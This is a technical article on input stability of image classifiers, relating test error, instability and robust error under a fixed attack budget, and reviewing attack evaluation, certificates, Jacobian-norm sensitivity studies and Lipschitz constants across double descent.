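# Input stability of learned models and their test error under a fixed attack budget

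## Stability, test error and test error under attack: definitions

Input stability is the degree to which a trained machine-learning model gives the same output when its input changes slightly. Interest in it grew in the early 2010s, when researchers noticed that image-recognition networks with excellent accuracy on ordinary photographs gave different outputs after alterations too faint for a person to see. This raises the questions of whether more stable models make fewer errors on new data, and whether a measured stability value predicts how often a model fails when an attacker may change each input by a fixed amount. Both questions depend on three error rates that are easy to confuse, and a short inequality connects them.

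### Classifiers, test data and the size of a change

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one of K classes. Most classifiers compute a score g_k(x) for every class k and return the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the function's parameters to fit a set of labelled examples, each a pair (x, y) of an input and its true class. Engineers then evaluate the classifier on test data, which are further examples from the same source that were not used in training. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. A small gap does not imply a small error, since a model that does equally badly on both sets has a gap of zero.

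Much of the evidence on stability comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as "ship" and "frog". Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives a list of 3,072 numbers, usually between 0 and 1.

A norm measures the size of a change to such a list. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Shifting all 3,072 numbers by 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file, has an ℓ∞ size of 0.031 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. Shifting only one number by 0.5 has a size of 0.5 in both norms. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 therefore allows the faint shift of the whole image and forbids the strong shift of one value, while an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 does the reverse. Both limits are standard for CIFAR-10.

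An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*) altered a photograph of a panda to fool an image network called GoogLeNet. They moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, choosing each direction to raise the network's loss, the quantity that training drives down. GoogLeNet had labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The altered picture looks the same, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the image's caption in a radiology review, *Convolutional neural networks*.

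Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model. Let the score be a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m. If an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score grows by ε·m·n, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε however large n is. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072) and ε = 8/255, the score grows by about 96m, as much as if the attacker had moved 96 values of average weight across their full range.

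### The fixed adversary

To turn such examples into an error rate, researchers have to say in advance what the attacker may do. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, attach to each input a set S of allowed changes and score the model on the worst member of that set. Their objective is the average over the data of

max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y),

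where L is the loss and θ stands for the model's parameters. In most work S contains every change whose norm is at most ε. That radius ε is the attack budget. The attacker may choose a different change for every input and knows the model completely.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) points out that, under this definition, an input counts as a failure if a harmful change exists within the radius, even if finding it would take an infeasible amount of computation.

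Diochnos and colleagues also separate three meanings of "adversarial example" that other authors often leave implicit. One can compare the model's answer at an altered input x′ with its answer at the original input x, with the true class of x, or with the true class of x′. The last comparison is the natural meaning of a mistake, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that experimenters usually cannot make it because they have no labels for altered inputs. They reuse the label of x instead, which is valid if no change within the budget alters the true class. Diochnos and colleagues call this assumption "truth proximity". It is reasonable when x and x′ look alike to a person, but it fails when the budget is large enough for an attack to change the true class.

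### Test error, instability and robust error

Let (x, y) be a random unseen example. The three rates are:

- Test error: R = the probability that f(x) ≠ y.
- Instability: U = the probability that f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some x′ within ε of x.
- Robust error: R_ε = the probability that f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ within ε of x.

Robust accuracy is 1 − R_ε. U requires no labels, since it compares the model only with itself. All three quantities refer to unseen data, and success on the training set can be a poor guide to them. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) describes networks that resist attack on almost 100% of their training images but on fewer than 60% of test images. These networks had undergone adversarial training, which uses inputs altered within the budget to raise the loss. The difference between robust accuracy on training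 data and on test data is the robust generalisation gap.

The inequality between the rates takes three steps.

If the model gets an input x wrong, then x also counts towards R_ε, because the choice x′ = x is within any budget. Therefore R ≤ R_ε.

If an allowed change turns x into x′ and f(x′) ≠ f(x), the true label y cannot equal both predictions, so the model is wrong at x or at x′. Since both points lie within the budget, x counts towards R_ε. This holds for every such input, so U ≤ R_ε.

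Finally take any input that counts towards R_ε, so that f(x′) ≠ y for some allowed x′. If the model was already wrong at x, the input counts towards R. If it was right at x, then f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y, so the prediction has flipped and the input counts towards U. Every robust failure thus appears in at least one of the two rates, which gives R_ε ≤ R + U. Together:

max(R, U) ≤ R_ε ≤ R + U

The same argument shows that R_ε exactly equals R + U minus the share of inputs that are both wrong and flippable, since R + U counts those inputs twice. Equivalently, robust error is test error plus the share of inputs that are right but flippable. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) calls that extra share the boundary error and states the split for two classes, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022)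 writes it out for any number of classes. These formulas hold without truth proximity, but that assumption is needed to interpret R_ε as a rate of genuine mistakes.

Suppose a model has a test error R of 5%, and an allowed change can flip its prediction on a fraction U = 40% of inputs. Out of 10,000 test inputs, it gets 500 wrong, and 4,000 can be flipped. If all 500 wrong inputs are among the flippable ones, robust error is 40%. If none are, it is 45%. The gap between these two extremes is the smaller of R and U, so for an accurate model, the exact value of U determines robust error to within a few percentage points.

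Stability alone does not imply low test error, with or without an attack. A classifier that answers "frog" to every image has U = 0 at every budget, but on ten equally common classes its test error is 90%, and the lower and upper bounds on R_ε are both 90% too. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* even constructs a two-class problem in which the classifier that always outputs "positive" has the lowest possible error under attack, although its ordinary error is large.

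Knowing the exact worst-case stability at radius ε would give tight bounds on robust error wherever test error is low, but nobody can compute it at scale. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) notes that finding the exact safe radius around even one input is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm stays fast as networks grow. It remains an open question how well measurable quantities can substitute for U.

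### Other properties with similar names

Algorithmic stability, an older notion from learning theory, measures how much a model's losses change when one training example is swapped and the model is retrained. Two toy procedures show that it is independent of input stability. A procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same jagged function has perfect algorithmic stability, yet tiny input changes flip that function's answers. If a procedure instead produces a model that predicts the first training label for every input, the model is perfectly input-stable, but swapping that one example can change every prediction.

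*Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) uses another related notion, algorithmic robustness. Its definition divides the space of examples into K cells and requires the loss at any point to be close to the loss at any training point in the same cell. Algorithmic robustness concerns differences in loss between training points and their neighbours, whereas U measures whether a prediction changes near an unseen input.

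### Why an average can mislead

The input margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point that the model classifies differently. U at budget ε is the share of inputs whose margin is no larger than ε. Class stability is the average margin over the data distribution. Diochnos and colleagues make the same distinction between "risk", the failure rate at one radius, and "robustness", the average distance an attacker must move an input.

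If model A has a margin of 1.0 at every input, and model B has a margin of 0.1 at half its inputs and 1.9 at the rest, both have a class stability of 1.0.

| Attack budget ε | Unstable share, model A | Unstable share, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 100% |

At ε = 0.5, no attack changes model A's predictions, while model B has a robust error of at least 50%, since U ≤ R_ε. At ε = 1.5 the order reverses, because none of A's inputs are stable and half of B's still are. The mean margin doesn't reflect this difference. It equals the area under the curve of stable share against ε, which is 1 × 1.0 = 1 for A and 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1 for B.

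### Attacks give lower bounds, certificates give upper bounds

Researchers estimate robust error by attacking the model. If an attack finds an allowed change to an input that makes the model answer wrongly, that input counts towards R_ε. If the attack finds nothing, a better attack may still succeed. The error rate measured under attack is therefore a lower bound on robust error, and the measured accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

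The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which steps repeatedly in the direction that raises the model's loss and, whenever a step leaves the allowed set, moves back to the nearest point inside it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as a failure if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one looks for the smallest change to the input that changes the model's answer, and one searches at random without using gradients.

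A lower bound on robust error can be far below the true value. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defence fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, so its true robust error was at least 73%, whereas the published evaluation gave a lower bound of 33%.

Some of these failures come from rounding. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant changes none of its answers, but it can make the computed gradient round to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. On one such model, an improved PGD with the standard loss left 79.67% accuracy, while AutoAttack left 40.22%.

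AutoAttack is now commonly used to measure test error under attack, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, uses it throughout. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 98 models on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 track, where the budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞. Their average test error is 12.5%, and their average error under AutoAttack is 46.6%. The most robust model has R = 6.4% and a measured R_ε of 24.7%, so the attack changed its predictions from right to wrong on 18.3% of test images, and its U, as defined above, is at least 18.3%.

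A certificate is a proof that no change within a given radius alters the model's prediction at an input. One common kind computes the radius by dividing the score margin by a Lipschitz constant. An input that is correctly classified and certified at radius ε cannot count towards R_ε. An input without a certificate might be vulnerable, or the proof method might be too weak to certify it. Counting every misclassified or uncertified input as a failure therefore gives an upper bound on robust error.

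When a classifier has both a certified accuracy and an accuracy under attack, its true robust accuracy lies between them. Croce and Hein describe a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Its certified accuracy is 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%, so its robust error is between 6.04% and 6.68%. The attack in the model's original evaluation left accuracy at 96.38%, which put robust error at only 3.62%.

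### Quantities that stand in for worst-case stability

The substitute that takes the least computation is to add random noise to each input and measure how often the prediction changes. If the noise stays within the budget, each change shows that the model is unstable at that input, so the measured frequency is a lower bound on U. This bound can be very loose. In the linear model above, the effects of random changes to individual coordinates mostly cancel. With 3,072 weights of equal size, the worst-case change moves the score about 55 times (√3,072) as far as a typical random change of the same ℓ∞ size.

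Training on random noise does not remove a network's weakness to attack. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network with their one-step gradient method at ε = 0.25, and it misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. A network trained with random shifts of ±0.25 on every pixel still misclassified 86.2%, while one trained on the attack itself misclassified 17.9%.

The score margin is the chosen class's score minus the next-highest score. A larger margin suggests that an attacker has more to overcome, but the margin also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the margin without changing how far any input is from one the model would classify differently.

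The Lipschitz constant supplies the missing scale. It is the smallest number L for which

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs, where g(x) is the list of scores. Doubling the scores doubles L as well, so the ratio of score margin to L does not change. The global constant covers the whole input space, including regions where no real data lie, and a local constant covers only a neighbourhood of one input. Computing the exact value is NP-hard even for very simple networks. Researchers often settle for an upper bound that multiplies the constants of the individual layers, and Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, call that product overly pessimistic, because it assumes that the most sensitive directions of successive layers line up perfectly.

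The Jacobian norm is the most local of these measures. The Jacobian at x is the matrix J of derivatives of every score with respect to every input value. A very small change δ to x changes the scores by approximately Jδ, so a small norm means that the scores change little close to x. A small norm gives no guarantee at distance ε, because a function can be flat at a point and steep a short distance away. The norm is practical to compute because it uses the same differentiation as training. Averaging it over test inputs gives one number per model, and this takes little enough compute to do for thousands of networks.

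## Jacobian norms and test error in thousands of image classifiers

A stable model might make fewer errors on new data because new examples often resemble training examples. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a training photograph of a frog, and its output hardly changes between that photograph and a similar new one. If the new photograph also shows a frog, the classifier labels it correctly too. This argument fails if no training example is close to the new one, or if the output does change between the two. A theorem from learning theory has one term for each of these failures.

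### A bound on the generalisation gap

Xu and Mannor (2011), in *Robustness and generalization*, start from the K cells of algorithmic robustness, which they fix before drawing the training data. Let r be the largest difference in loss between a training example and any other point in its cell. If the n training examples are independent draws from one source and the loss lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ

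|expected loss on new data − average training loss| ≤ r + M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n).

When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, M is 1 and the left side is the size of the generalisation gap.

The proof first replaces the true probability of each cell with the share of training examples in that cell. These shares are slightly off, and the square-root term bounds the sum of their errors over all K cells. The proof then replaces the loss at a new point with the loss at a training example in the same cell, which changes the loss by at most r.

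CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With K = 10,000 cells, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the sum under the root is 13,863 + 6, and √(13,869/50,000) is about 0.53. Even if r were zero, the theorem would only guarantee that a network with no training errors has a test error of at most about 53%. The square-root term is 0.05 or less only if there are at most 85 cells. Above about 36,000 cells it exceeds 1, so the bound holds for every classifier.

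Images need far more cells than that. Dividing the range of only 12 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values into halves, with separate cells for each of the ten classes, gives 40,960 cells. Dividing all 3,072 gives more than 10^924. K grows exponentially with the number of input values, and using larger cells to reduce K would increase r.

Xu and Mannor work out this trade-off for a neural network with d layers. If every cell has width γ, then r = (αβ)^d γ. Here α is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any unit, and β is the steepest slope of the activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies to its weighted sum. With α = 2, β = 1 and ten layers, r is 1,024γ. Keeping r at 0.1 then requires cells about 0.0001 wide, which divides the range of each pixel value into about 10,000 intervals. The number of units per layer does not appear in r, so a wide network can have as small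 an r as a narrow one.

They also prove that a learning method's generalisation gap shrinks to zero with more data if and only if the method is "weakly robust". This supports input stability less than it may seem to, because weak robustness places no condition on how the loss varies between nearby inputs. It only requires the average loss on almost every fresh sample to approach the training loss.

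### Later versions of the bound

The 2018 Princeton blog post *how to generalize algorithmically* praises the framework but calls the Xu–Mannor result "a pretty weak bound." Most later work tries to shrink one of the bound's two terms.

No one can remove the √K for every possible data distribution, but real images probably fill few of the cells. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* therefore counts only the T cells that contain at least one training example, and K survives only inside a logarithm. For a loss of at most 1, the square-root term becomes

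(√2 + 1) √(T ln(2K/δ)/n) + 2T ln(2K/δ)/n.

With a billion cells, of which the 50,000 training images occupy 50, the original term is 167 and the new one is 0.43. The new term is still far above the test error of a good classifier, and it rises to 1.7 if the images occupy 500 cells.

The other term, r, is also a problem when the loss counts errors, because r can then only be 0 or 1. If the model gets a training example right and some other possible example in the same cell wrong, even in just one cell, then r = 1 and the bound is useless for any K. *Gentle robustness implies Generalization* (2024) shows that when the classes overlap, such bounds cannot converge to the true error of even the best possible classifier.

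In *Upper Bounds on the Generalization Error of Deep Learning Models*, Nuhu, Kebria and colleagues (2026) trace much of the looseness to treating r as one number for the whole input space. They scale r in each region by the numbers of stable and unstable samples there, so one unstable point no longer makes the whole bound loose. Their bounds stay below 1 for a range of robust networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and are tighter than the existing bounds they compare against. In *The Price of Robustness*, Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) prove a different bound, for finite sets of classifiers, that improves as class stability grows.

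*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić et al., 2017) uses the Xu–Mannor framework to bound the generalization gap in terms of the Jacobian norm. The input margin connects the norm to the framework's cells. If every training example is at least γ from the classifier's boundary, cells of width γ have r = 0. Where the Jacobian norm is small all around a training example, an attacked image or a new photograph must be far from that example before the scores change enough to change the predicted class. Smaller norms therefore allow wider margins, and so wider and fewer cells.

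### Networks that make no training errors

These bounds are too loose to predict any real network's test error, but they do suggest that networks with smaller Jacobian norms should have smaller gaps. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* by training 335,671 fully connected networks, in which each unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They drew the settings at random: from 1 to 65,536 units per layer, from 2 to 65 layers, five activation functions, five optimisation methods, several sizes of initial weights, and true or random training labels. A smaller experiment and tests on single images also used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in MNIST's format.

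Most of the comparisons include only networks that classify every training image correctly, which left 2,160 networks on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 the threshold was 99.9%, and 2,097 networks met it. For a network with no training errors, the generalisation gap equals the test error, so whatever correlates with one correlates with the other. This requirement also excludes classifiers that are stable only because they ignore their input, such as one that labels every image "frog".

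Parameter count is a poor guide to which of the 2,160 networks is best. The network with the lowest generalization gap had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one able to fit the data. Novak and colleagues wanted a measure of complexity that would rank such a network as simple, so they looked at how networks behave near real images. They illustrate the idea with the function x³ sin x, which looks more complicated than x but is almost constant between −0.01 and 0.01.

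### What the Jacobian norm measures

A classifier's scores can be any numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

p_k = exp(g_k) / Σ_j exp(g_j),

and Novak and colleagues take the Jacobian J of these probabilities, so J_ij is the derivative of the i-th probability with respect to the j-th input value. They measure its size with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and average it over test images. This requires no labels.

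The Frobenius norm describes the average response to random noise. Add to each input value an independent Gaussian amount Δ_j with mean zero and variance σ², small enough that J hardly changes. The i-th probability then changes by approximately Σ_j J_ij Δ_j. Squaring this gives a sum of terms J_ij J_ik Δ_j Δ_k over all pairs of input values j and k. Because the noise values are independent with mean zero, the average of Δ_j Δ_k is zero unless j = k, when it is σ². Only the squared terms survive:

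average of (change in p_i)² ≈ σ² Σ_j J_ij².

For faint noise, summing the expected squared changes over the classes gives σ²‖J‖_F². The root-mean-square change in the probabilities is therefore σ‖J‖_F, which doubles when the norm doubles.

Their other measure counts transitions between regions of the input space. Many of the networks use the ReLU activation function, max(x, 0), which is made of two straight pieces. A network of such units is linear within each region and changes slope at the borders. To find the borders, Novak and colleagues record which piece of its activation function each unit is using, and any change marks a new region. They count these changes as they move a test image through a closed loop of sideways-shifted copies, which keeps the path close to realistic images. Unlike the Jacobian norm, which measures slope, the count is a rough measure of curvature.

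### Results near the data and far from it

Novak and colleagues tested whether trained networks treat real images differently from arbitrary inputs. They trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and averaged its behaviour along three kinds of ellipse. The Jacobian norm was roughly constant along a random ellipse, which almost certainly passes nowhere near an image of a digit. On an ellipse through three training images of different digits, the norm dropped sharply near each image and rose in between. It stayed lower on an ellipse through three images of the same digit than on the one through different digits, because the points in between look more like digits. Transitions followed the same pattern.

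Training thus makes a network stable near the data but leaves it sensitive elsewhere. Measuring sensitivity over the whole input space would mix these two regions, although the test images lie only in the stable one.

Novak and colleagues next compared pairs of networks that differ in one respect. In each pair, the network with the smaller gap also had the lower Jacobian norm.

| Version with the smaller gap | Compared with | Jacobian norm | Transitions |
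|---|---|---|---|
| True training labels | Random labels | Lower | Fewer |
| Shifted and mirrored copies of training images | Original images only | Lower | Fewer |
| ReLU activation | HardSigmoid activation | Lower | Fewer |
| Training in small batches | Training on all images at once | Lower | No match with the gap |

The random-label comparison shows most clearly that sensitivity carries information that training accuracy does not. Both networks in a pair fit all 50,000 labels, but one was trained on random labels. Fitting those required outputs that change more in response to small input changes near the data.

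The ReLU networks were less sensitive to their inputs than the HardSigmoid networks. This was surprising because HardSigmoid is flat outside a narrow interval and never exceeds 1, while ReLU has no upper limit.

Two of the comparisons are less well controlled. Networks trained on shifted and mirrored images rarely reach 100% accuracy on the originals, so Novak and colleagues dropped that requirement for this comparison and checked that test accuracy also rose. In the comparison of batch sizes, the full-batch networks used an optimiser called L-BFGS, while the others used methods designed for small batches, so the pairs differ in optimiser as well as batch size.

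When all the settings varied at once, the Jacobian norm still rose with the generalisation gap on all four datasets. The number of transitions did not, because a network with more units has more places for a transition to occur. Transitions are therefore useful for comparing networks of the same size. The Jacobian's dimensions depend only on the numbers of inputs and classes, so its norm can also be used to compare networks of different sizes.

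### Single images and the effect of confidence

A measure that works on average may still be a poor predictor for a particular image. Novak and colleagues compared the Jacobian norm at 1,000 individual test images with the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p when the network gives the correct class probability p. Images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

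The formula for softmax explains this. With two classes, the derivative of the first probability is exactly

∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) · ∂(g₁ − g₂)/∂x.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at both p = 0.99 and p = 0.01. A network that is sure of its answer therefore has a small softmax Jacobian, whether the answer is right or wrong. Novak and colleagues derive an approximate version for many classes, in which the norm for the correct class is proportional to p(1 − p), up to a factor between two fixed limits, if the derivatives of the scores have about the same size for every class and every input. The network is undecided on test images with a high norm, and it often misclassifies such images.

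The paper reports in a footnote, without figures, that the Jacobian of the raw scores predicted test performance less well, and it cites this analysis as the explanation. The raw-score Jacobian lacks the factor p(1 − p). If the remaining factor hardly varies from input to input, it carries little information about which images are hard. The raw-score Jacobian also depends on the scale of the scores, as the score margin does.

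The same formula makes the main result harder to interpret, because the softmax norm depends on both the slope of the scores and the uncertainty of the predictions. A network could have a low average norm because its scores change slowly around test images or because it classifies nearly all of them with high confidence. The norm's correlation with the gap could come from either, but only the first is stability in the theorem's sense.

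### Output sensitivity in convolutional networks

All of these networks were fully connected, but by 2018 most good image classifiers were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, extended the study to convolutional networks with a measure that is faster to compute. They add Gaussian noise to an input, average the resulting changes in the raw scores over the classes, and take the variance of this average over inputs and noise. Computing this variance, which they call S, requires only forward passes through the network, so it took 0.085 seconds per network, compared with 1.17 seconds for the Jacobian.

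The paper also gives a rough derivation of why S should track test loss. It splits a network's squared error into bias, the error of the average prediction over many training runs; variance, the spread between runs; and label error, which it takes to be zero. If training loss is near zero, the paper argues, bias is small and variance dominates. Under strong assumptions about the weights, variance is proportional to S, so test loss L is roughly proportional to √S.

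Across several families of convolutional network trained on part of CIFAR-10, the logarithms of L and S had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight line. Familiar improvements to networks lowered both quantities along the same line. A convolutional network had lower sensitivity and loss than a fully connected one with the same 450,000 parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers during training, greatly reduced both. For fully connected networks with standard normal weights, the predicted sensitivity is proportional to (H/2)^M for M layers of H units. This value is nearly the same for a four-layer network with 500 units per layer and a five-layer network with 165, and the two had the same measured sensitivity and loss. Under the same initialisation and without techniques such as batch normalisation, the sensitivity of an untrained network predicted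 its loss after training.

The 2020 results contradict the 2018 footnote on raw scores versus probabilities. Forouzesh and colleagues computed both measures before and after softmax for four widely used architectures on CIFAR-10, with test accuracy up to 87%.

| Measure | Correlation with test loss |
|---|---|
| Jacobian norm after softmax | 0.116 |
| Jacobian norm before softmax | 0.414 |
| S after softmax | 0.381 |
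| S before softmax | 0.648 |

The proposed explanation is again the factor p(1 − p). A confident wrong answer has a tiny softmax Jacobian, which makes an inaccurate network look stable.

The disagreement probably arises partly because the studies compared sensitivity with different measures. Novak and colleagues used the generalisation gap, in which every error counts the same. Forouzesh and colleagues used cross-entropy loss, which grows with the network's confidence in a wrong answer and so gives the most weight to confident errors, the ones a softmax Jacobian misses. The architectures also differed, and neither comparison isolates one cause.

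Using test loss as the target also makes S look like a better predictor than it is. Forouzesh and colleagues note that dividing all of a classifier's scores by a constant a leaves its accuracy unchanged but divides the loss by roughly a and S by a². Classifiers that differ only in the scale of their scores would therefore lie close to the predicted line, L proportional to √S, even though they all have the same test error. Rescaling the scores so that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies can strengthen the link between S and the error rate.

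S measures how much the average of all the scores moves, but adding the same amount to every score changes neither the predicted class nor the loss. S can therefore predict errors only insofar as networks with sensitive average scores also have sensitive differences between scores. The correlation falls from 0.97 across many small and large networks to 0.65 among four strong architectures, which suggests that S separates poor networks from good ones better than it ranks the good ones.

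### Correlation, average changes and the missing attacker

None of these experiments changes sensitivity while holding everything else fixed. Random labels, activation functions and batch normalisation change many properties of a network at once, so lower sensitivity could be a by-product of whatever reduces the error. Forouzesh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019), which discusses the difference between correlation and cause. Novak and colleagues conjecture that large networks find less sensitive functions because they have more ways to fit the data. They also warn against applying the result to tasks such as weather forecasting, where nearby inputs may require different outputs.

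The experiments also do not include an attacker. Novak and colleagues say that they study average-case sensitivity and typical test examples, whereas work on adversarial examples concerns specific changes to inputs. For very small changes, however, average-case and worst-case sensitivity are closely related. With ten classes, the probabilities always sum to 1, so J has rank at most nine, and its Frobenius norm is between one and three times the largest response to an ℓ2 change of unit length. The norm at a given input therefore determines the effect of the worst tiny ℓ2 change to within a factor of three.

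An attack budget is not tiny, however, and the derivative of a softmax output can be close to zero even when an attack within the budget can change the classifier's answer. Take a two-class linear classifier whose score difference is c times the distance from its boundary, and an input 0.25 away from that boundary. With c = 10, the classifier's probability for its answer is 0.92, and the derivative of that probability has length 0.70. With c = 100, the answer and the boundary are the same, but the derivative has length about 10⁻⁹. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can change the answer in both cases.

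## Smoothness and test error as models grow: the double descent experiments

Novak and colleagues and Forouzesh and colleagues compared networks that often differed in many ways. A cleaner test is to change one property of a network and track stability and test error together. Several groups have varied size, because test error rises and falls in a distinctive way as a network grows. If stability governs test error, a measure of stability should follow the same curve.

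### Why test error peaks

In the classical account, a model's test error first falls as the model gains parameters, because it captures more of the pattern in the data, and then rises, because it starts to fit chance features of the training set. In still larger models, test error falls a second time, a pattern that Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named "double descent" in 2019. Test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a model fits its training data perfectly. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that Belkin's paper also found double descent in random forests, so it is not specific to neural networks.

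Linear regression shows how smoothness could be involved in double descent. Suppose there are 100 training examples, each with d independent standard normal inputs, and the labels are pure noise with variance 1. The model predicts w·x, so its Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 is ‖w‖, the length of its weight vector. On a new example, the prediction has variance ‖w‖² and is independent of the label, so the expected squared error is 1 + ‖w‖². At d = 100, exactly one w fits every label, and it can be very long. Above 100, infinitely many fit, and gradient descent started from zero finds the shortest. The average of ‖w‖² is d/(99 − d) for d below 99 and 100/(d − 101) for d above 101.

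| Input values d | Average squared Lipschitz constant | Expected squared test error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 12.1 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

In this example smoothness and test error are the same quantity, up to a constant. Nothing guarantees that in a neural network.

Parameter count is only a rough guide to where the threshold lies. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) explains a more general measure, effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit with almost no error. Test error can peak when this number is close to the size of the training set, so longer training can take a model through the peak, as extra width can. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimates how many parameters networks effectively use on CIFAR-10 test images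 and finds that bigger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions there.

The peak in test error is also easy to avoid. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it should not appear under common practices such as early stopping, and studies of how language models improve with size generally do not find it. To produce it, researchers often mislabel part of the training set and train for a long time without regularisation.

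### Slopes at the training images

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, trained convolutional networks at widths from 1 to 64. Width is the number of filters in the first stage, and the number of filters doubles at each of the three later stages. They did the same with ResNet18, a deeper convolutional network with shortcut connections. They replaced 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones but kept the true labels for CIFAR-100. They used no weight decay or batch normalisation, so that size would be the main influence on smoothness.

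Their measure is the empirical Lipschitz constant,

√( (1/N) Σₙ ‖J(xₙ)‖₂² ),

where the sum runs over the N training images and J(xₙ) is the Jacobian of the raw scores at image xₙ. The norm ‖J‖₂ is the largest change in the scores per unit of ℓ2 change in the input, so it describes the worst direction at each image. The formula then averages over images. This average cannot exceed the steepest slope anywhere, which makes it a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

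The convolutional networks first fitted every CIFAR-10 training label at width 14, and the ResNets at width 5. In both families, the constant and the test error peaked at about that width, and the constant then fell as the networks grew wider. A convolutional network of width 64 has 1.56 million parameters, about 16 times as many as one of width 16, yet its scores change more slowly around the training images. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Gamba and colleagues also found it in transformers trained to translate text, where they measured the slope of the loss.

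The pattern also held on test images and on random pixel noise, where the constant was close to its value on the training images. Novak and colleagues had found that networks are much flatter near real images than elsewhere, but they measured the slope of the softmax probabilities. High confidence may explain part of the difference, because it flattens the probabilities near training images without flattening the scores.

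### Slopes in the inputs and in the weights

It's not obvious why a larger network, which is capable of steeper functions, should end up with a flatter one. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman look for the answer in the weights. Take one score f, and let the network's first layer multiply the input x by a weight matrix W. Write g for the derivative of f with respect to the product Wx. The chain rule gives

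derivative with respect to the input: Wᵀg
derivative with respect to the weights: g xᵀ

The length of Wᵀg is at most ‖W‖‖g‖, and the size of g xᵀ is exactly ‖g‖‖x‖. Eliminating ‖g‖ leaves

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W f‖.

If small changes to the weights hardly affect the score, small changes to the input cannot affect it much either, unless the first-layer weights are large or the input is close to zero.

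When a network trained with squared loss has no training error, the average of ‖∇f‖² over the training set, with the gradient taken over all the weights, equals the total curvature of the loss with respect to those weights. A network at a flat minimum of the loss therefore has gentle slopes at its training inputs. The measured curvature and the distance that most layers' weights had moved from their starting values both peaked near the interpolation threshold. Networks start out almost flat because their initial weights are small. Wide networks reach zero training error in fewer epochs (passes through the training data), so Gamba and colleagues suggest that these networks fit the data while staying closer to that flat start.

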